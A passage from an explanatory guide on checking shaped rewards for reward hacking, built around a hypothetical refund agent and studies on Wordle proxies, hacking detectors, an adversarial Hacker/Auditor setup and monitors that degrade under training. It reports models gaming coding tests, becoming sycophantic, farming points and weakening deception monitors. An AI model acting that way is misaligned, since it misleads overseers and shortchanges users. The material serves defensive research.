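Once designers have seen the results, they can easily convince themselves that the best measure is the one that favors their reward. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, used a formal procedure to choose true objectives for 15 test environments, including games and simulated robots. Three researchers and two industry practitioners each proposed definitions. They then rated each definition's relevance from 1 to 5 and explained their ratings in writing,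 over three rounds of a modified Delphi process (a structured way of reaching agreement). A definition needed ratings of 4 or 5 from at least 80% of the experts and a kappa (agreement beyond chance) above 0.7. For simulated applications, the experts also played the roles of users, developers and business stakeholders to look for conflicts.

People can agree on a measure that isn't valid. Five managers at the retailer could all settle on repeat contacts and cost, and forget the customers who give up. Playing the role of a customer might reveal this omission, though asking real customers seems better. Shihab and colleagues acknowledge that their approach needs a well-defined objective, which limits its use when people disagree about the goal.

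*A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs*, an exploratory post by one researcher, shows why pass marks should also be set before training. The researcher trained a language model with 0.5 billion parameters to play Wordle, a word-guessing game in which green tiles mark letters in the right place and yellow tiles mark correct letters in the wrong place. The proxy gave points for tiles, and the true score was higher for faster solutions. Before training on a proxy, the researcher required a competent player to earn at least 1.5 times as many points as a random one, and the points to have a correlation of at least 0.30 with the true score. A proxy that gave more points for yellow than for green passed with a correlation of 0.67, while one that rewarded only yellow failed with a correlation of −0.16.

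Under a second criterion, a trained policy counted as hacked if its proxy score rose and its true score fell. One policy met this criterion with a drop of 0.051 in its true score. The researcher then noticed that different policies had been playing different secret words. When all policies played the same words, two repeats of the training gave changes of −0.002 and +0.002, and the researcher withdrew the result. The criterion stayed fixed throughout, so the researcher couldn't use the correction to justify changing it.

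The retailer might require the shaped agent to beat the unshaped one by three percentage points on audited success in each of two training runs, without shortchanging customers by a larger amount. The right thresholds depend on how much mistakes cost the retailer, and no study provides a general one.

### Collecting attempts from several policies

The sample should include attempts from the base policy, some partly trained versions, a policy trained without the points and one trained hard on the points alone. The last is the most useful for finding exploits. In the earlier example of a rare exploit, 0.1% of the base policy's attempts consisted of repeated lookups, so a sample of 300 would have a 74% chance of containing none. Mild training on the points (β = 2) raised the share to 1.5%, which reduces the chance of missing the exploit to 1%. The retailer would need about 4,500 attempts from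 the base policy to reach the same 1%.

However, hard training doesn't always lead to an exploit. The Wordle researcher tried seven times to produce a hacked policy with GRPO and failed each time. In most of the early attempts, dragging out a game earned only about 0.03 to 0.04 more than playing well, and the model often became a better player. One policy trained on the yellow-heavy proxy solved 68% of games, compared with 57.5% before training. Adding up the points over a game instead of averaging them raised this advantage of dragging out a game to about 1.2, but the policy exploited it only temporarily, and removing the KL penalty made no difference.

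The researcher finally got policies that hacked the reward by having the model imitate a scripted player that farmed tiles. Designers can also script the exploits they fear by hand. The retailer could script an agent that looks up the same order twenty times, cites the policy, refuses every refund and closes politely, then see how many points it earns.

### What a clean sample shows

If a share q of a policy's attempts contain an exploit, the chance of seeing none in n independent attempts is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that a clean sample leaves plausible:

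q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n.

For 300 clean attempts, the upper limit is 1% with 95% confidence. Getting it down to 0.1% takes about 3,000.

This limit applies only to the policy and the mix of tasks in the sample. Even a low limit doesn't rule out a problem, because a rare exploit can occur many times during training. A run of 1,000 updates with 64 attempts each produces 64,000 attempts, so an exploit that stays at 0.1% would occur about 64 times, and training could reinforce it each time.

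The attempts may not be independent either. If the 300 consist of ten attempts at each of 30 requests, and the exploit works only on certain requests, the retailer has closer to 30 observations than 300. The upper limit on the share of requests where the exploit works is then about 10%. Reviewers also miss some exploits. If they recognize only 80%, the limit for 300 independent attempts rises from 1% to about 1.2%.

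Reading the highest-scoring attempts is more efficient than reading a random sample. Suppose the retailer has 10,000 recorded attempts and reads the top 300. If the exploit always scores high enough to be among them, finding none limits its rate to about 0.03%, because reading those 300 effectively checks all 10,000. But the retailer would miss a polite refusal that earns a middling score, so it should read some random attempts too. It can then report the high-progress failure rate at several thresholds.

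### Stress tests and automatic detectors

Designers can also edit recorded attempts in ways that shouldn't affect the score, as Gao and colleagues did when they padded correct solutions with nonsense. The retailer could repeat a lookup in a successful conversation and recalculate the score. If it rises, the designers have found a fault in the reward without training anything.

Automatic detectors can narrow down what people need to read. Shihab and colleagues built six for a study they retitled *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* in January 2026. In the original version, one detector flagged attempts with an unusual ratio of proxy reward to true performance, another flagged a sharp fall in the correlation between the two, and a third flagged odd sequences of actions. Experts labeled 2,156 attempts, of which 21.3% contained hacking. Together, the detectors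 caught 81.7% of the attempts with hacking, and 78.4% of their alarms were correct.

Those figures imply false alarms on about 6% of the attempts without hacking. If hacking occurred in only 1% of attempts, about 12% of the same detectors' alarms would be correct. Two of the detectors also need the true score, so they can't replace it.

The study describes 15,247 attempts across what appear to be 750 training runs, or about 20 per run, which is hard to reconcile with its report that hacking usually emerged between attempts 200 and 800. In a separate experiment with 600 runs, close agreement between the reward and the true objective reduced hacking by 31.2%, and dense rewards reduced it by 18.7% compared with sparse ones. The latter result is some evidence that density itself is not to blame for hacking, but the environments were artificial.

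### Training an adversary to find exploits

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, trained a language model, the Hacker, to earn high scores from a fixed reward model while avoiding detection. A second model, the Auditor, learned to recognize exploits from the reward model's internal activations. The two trained against each other, so the Auditor kept seeing new tricks. The researchers then froze the Auditor and used it while training an ordinary policy, with the reward

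gated reward = R × A^γ,

where R is the reward model's score, A is the Auditor's estimate that the answer is genuine, and γ sets how strongly doubt reduces the reward.

They compared this with ordinary PPO training, and with retraining the reward model on the Hacker's exploits. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B, a model from Meta:

| | Before training | Ordinary training | Retrained reward model | With the Auditor |
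|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy rate | 34.1% | 67.6% | 43.1% | 36.4% |
| Gamed the coding tests | 3.8% | 56.9% | 32.3% | 18.4% |
| Solved the coding problem | 31.6% | 37.1% | 36.8% | 38.4% |

The Auditor removed most of the hacking without reducing coding ability, but the model still gamed the tests almost five times as often as before training. Auditors trained on sycophancy or overlong answers detected gamed coding tests with AUROCs of only 0.58 and 0.55, respectively, so an Auditor's approval is weak evidence that a model is free of exploits unlike those in the Auditor's training.

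The refund agent's points come from a formula, which has no internal activations for an Auditor to read. The retailer could still train a Hacker in simulation by giving an agent its points only when an attempt fails the database check, so that training searches directly for high-scoring failures. This method is an inference from the work of Beigi and colleagues, who didn't test it. It would miss exploits that pass the check, such as promising the money too early.

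### Pilot runs with and without shaping

In a pilot, designers train one group of policies with the points and another without them, using the same starting model and the same number of attempts. Each group needs several random seeds, since a single run can succeed or fail by luck. At regular intervals, the designers test each policy on separate tasks and plot both the points and the true-goal measure against the amount of training. The retailer would audit simulated conversations at each checkpoint and save the live A/B test for the final candidates.

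The proxy and true score curves can move in four combinations. The Wordle testbed has examples of three, all starting from a policy with a proxy score of about 0.39 and a true score of about 0.25.

| Proxy | True score | Example (proxy, true score) | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Up | More practice imitating good play (0.516, 0.527) | Continue, and keep measuring |
| Up | Down | Imitating a player that farms tiles early in the game (0.527, 0.207) | Stop and repair the reward |
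| Down | Down | Imitating the highest-scoring of its own games (0.365, 0.172) | Look for a fault in the training method |
| Down | Up | None built | Check whether the reward penalizes good behavior |

The policies in the first two rows have nearly the same proxy score, so they couldn't have been distinguished by that score alone. The success rate would also have been misleading, because the hacked policy solved 64.5% of its games, up from 53%, but took longer over them, which lowered its true score. A retailer that plotted only the points and the database check could approve an agent that passes the check more often but wastes customers' time.

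Designers also have to decide how long a pilot should run. Beigi and colleagues found that in ordinary training on overlong answers, true performance peaked early and then fell while the reward kept rising. Gaming of the coding tests began abruptly. With sycophancy, reward and true performance stayed together for a long time before separating, so a short pilot would have missed the problem. At least one pilot should therefore run longer than the planned final training. Measuring only at the end is also risky, because one Wordle policy prolonged its games to six turns partway through training but was back to 3.75 by the last update.

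Designers can try to judge a new policy from old logs instead of running it. Off-policy evaluation gives more weight to recorded attempts that the new policy would have been likely to produce. In the Wordle testbed, it worked well for a policy close to the one that had produced the logs, with an estimated proxy score of 0.397 against measured scores of 0.385 to 0.401. For the three hacked policies, almost none of the 2,000 recorded games carried useful weight. The policy that had greatly improved had an effective sample of only about 60 games. None of six statistics based on the weights could identify hacking specifically. Designers can tell from the logs that a policy has moved too far to judge this way, but they then have to run it.

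The testbed uses one small game and one very small model, most results come from a single seed, and every confirmed hacked policy learned from a script that exploited the same proxy. Because of these limits, the results show what can happen but can't be used to estimate how often it happens.

### Repairing a reward that fails

A failed pilot doesn't mean that designers must start again. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, keep the original reward and learn a correction from human preferences:

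repaired reward = original reward + g,

where g is a neural network that scores each transition from one state to the next. People compare attempts by a policy trained on the current reward with attempts by a reference policy, such as an earlier agent. If the original reward ranked a pair correctly, training keeps g close to zero for both attempts. If it ranked the pair wrongly, training prefers to lower the reward for the worse attempt rather than raise it for the better one. Designers then train a policy on the repaired reward and collect more comparisons.

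The refund retailer would compare conversations full of repeated lookups with ordinary ones, and g could learn to subtract points for the repeats. The method suits rewards that are mostly right but too generous in a few places. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues report that it matched or beat the alternatives on reward-hacking benchmarks and needed substantially fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch. However, they simulated the preferences with a formula that adds random mistakes. Real reviewers may all make the same mistake, and the repair would then build it into the reward.

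After designers repair a shaped reward, they need to test it as they would a new one, with new attempts to exploit it and a new pilot. Otherwise they are designing by trial and error and may overfit the reward to the failures they have already seen.

### Limiting how much depends on the points

Even a reward that passes should have limited influence. A cap on the total points per attempt prevents unlimited farming. Designers can also fade the points out as the agent improves:

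reward = success reward + w × points,

with w falling from 1 to 0. A natural time to finish the fade is when successes are common enough to guide training alone. At a success rate of 5%, about 96% of groups of 64 attempts contain at least one success. This threshold is an inference, although it fits the finding that partial credit followed by an all-or-nothing reward can work better than the all-or-nothing reward throughout.

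GRPO complicates fading because it divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group. When every attempt in a group fails, only the shaped reward varies, so the division cancels its weight w and shrinking w has no effect. Designers have to eventually set w to exactly zero or remove the division. Fading also doesn't reliably undo habits. An agent that learned to repeat lookups loses no reward by continuing if it still passes the check.

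They should then use the true-goal measure to choose which checkpoint to release. Suppose ten checkpoints are equally good and the retailer audits 400 separate attempts from each. At a success rate near 50%, each estimate has a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, and the highest-scoring checkpoint will look almost four points better than it is, on average. The retailer should audit that checkpoint again on fresh cases before reporting its success rate.

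The amount of evidence needed depends on how the shaped reward will be used. If a person only uses the points to choose which conversations to read first, a good AUROC within tasks is probably sufficient, because a mistake wastes a few minutes. Choosing the best of 16 attempts also requires checking the highest scores. Training requires pilots at least as long as the planned run, and releasing the agent to customers requires a randomized test. A positive theoretical bound on true improvement can add reassurance, but the bound is often too loose to be decisive.

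### When to repeat the tests

A validated reward can stop working after even a seemingly minor change to the starting model, the tasks or the training method. In the Wordle testbed, the yellow-heavy proxy passed its initial test, but adding up the points instead of averaging them made the exploit about 30 times as valuable. After any change to the model, the algorithm or the way the code combines rewards, the retailer should at least rerun a short pilot and read the highest-scoring attempts. It can reserve full live tests for larger changes. It should also take a separate sample of any new kind of request, such as refunds for subscriptions.

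### Training on the true goal instead

If a designer can measure the true goal quickly and cheaply, and the agent already succeeds fairly often, the designer should train on that measure directly, because shaping adds risk for little benefit. On the airline tasks, even the corrected points gave no detectable gain over the success signal alone.

Measuring the true goal a few thousand times takes far less money and time than measuring it at every step of training. Suppose an audit costs $5. Auditing 400 attempts at each of ten checkpoints costs $20,000, while auditing all 64,000 attempts in a training run costs $320,000. Delay is a bigger problem than cost, because if each of 1,000 updates had to wait 30 days for repeat contacts, training would take 82 years.

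Training on the true-goal measure can also be too slow even when the measure is quick to compute. In the Wordle testbed, a program could check instantly whether the model had solved a game, but the original model solved so few that many groups contained no success. The researcher first had it imitate a scripted player, then trained it with solving as the main reward. Imitation is an alternative to shaping when good examples are available. When they aren't, designers may need a shaped reward to get the first successes, and the true-goal measure to find out what else the model learned from that reward.

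### When the measure becomes a target

Another objection is that repeated checking turns the true-goal measure into one more proxy. Designers who discard every version that fails an audit select for agents that pass audits, whether or not customers are better off.

Picking the run with the best audit results can favor agents that fool the auditors, but much less strongly than training on the audits would. If one training run in 100 happens to produce such an agent, picking the best of 20 runs selects one at most 18% of the time. Training on the audits would favor such agents at every update. Useless rewards that pass by chance are the more immediate problem. If a useless reward has a 5% chance of passing, and the designers try 20 independent variants, the chance that at least one passes is 64%.

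A measure can become less reliable even when it is kept out of training. *held out monitors sometimes degrade even when not trained*, a post on preliminary experiments, reports that training against a language-model monitor sometimes made a separate deception probe less accurate, and that training against the probe sometimes made the monitor less accurate. This happened even though the two measures seemed quite different, since the probe reads the model's internal activations.

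The retailer can reduce these problems by counting how many versions it has tried, adding new requests over time and saving one set of cases for a single final test. It should also avoid reusing audits that influenced the reward. If it adds a penalty because auditors complained about repeated lookups, it needs new cases, and preferably different auditors, to learn whether the agent has stopped wasting customers' time or now wastes it in a way the first auditors wouldn't notice.
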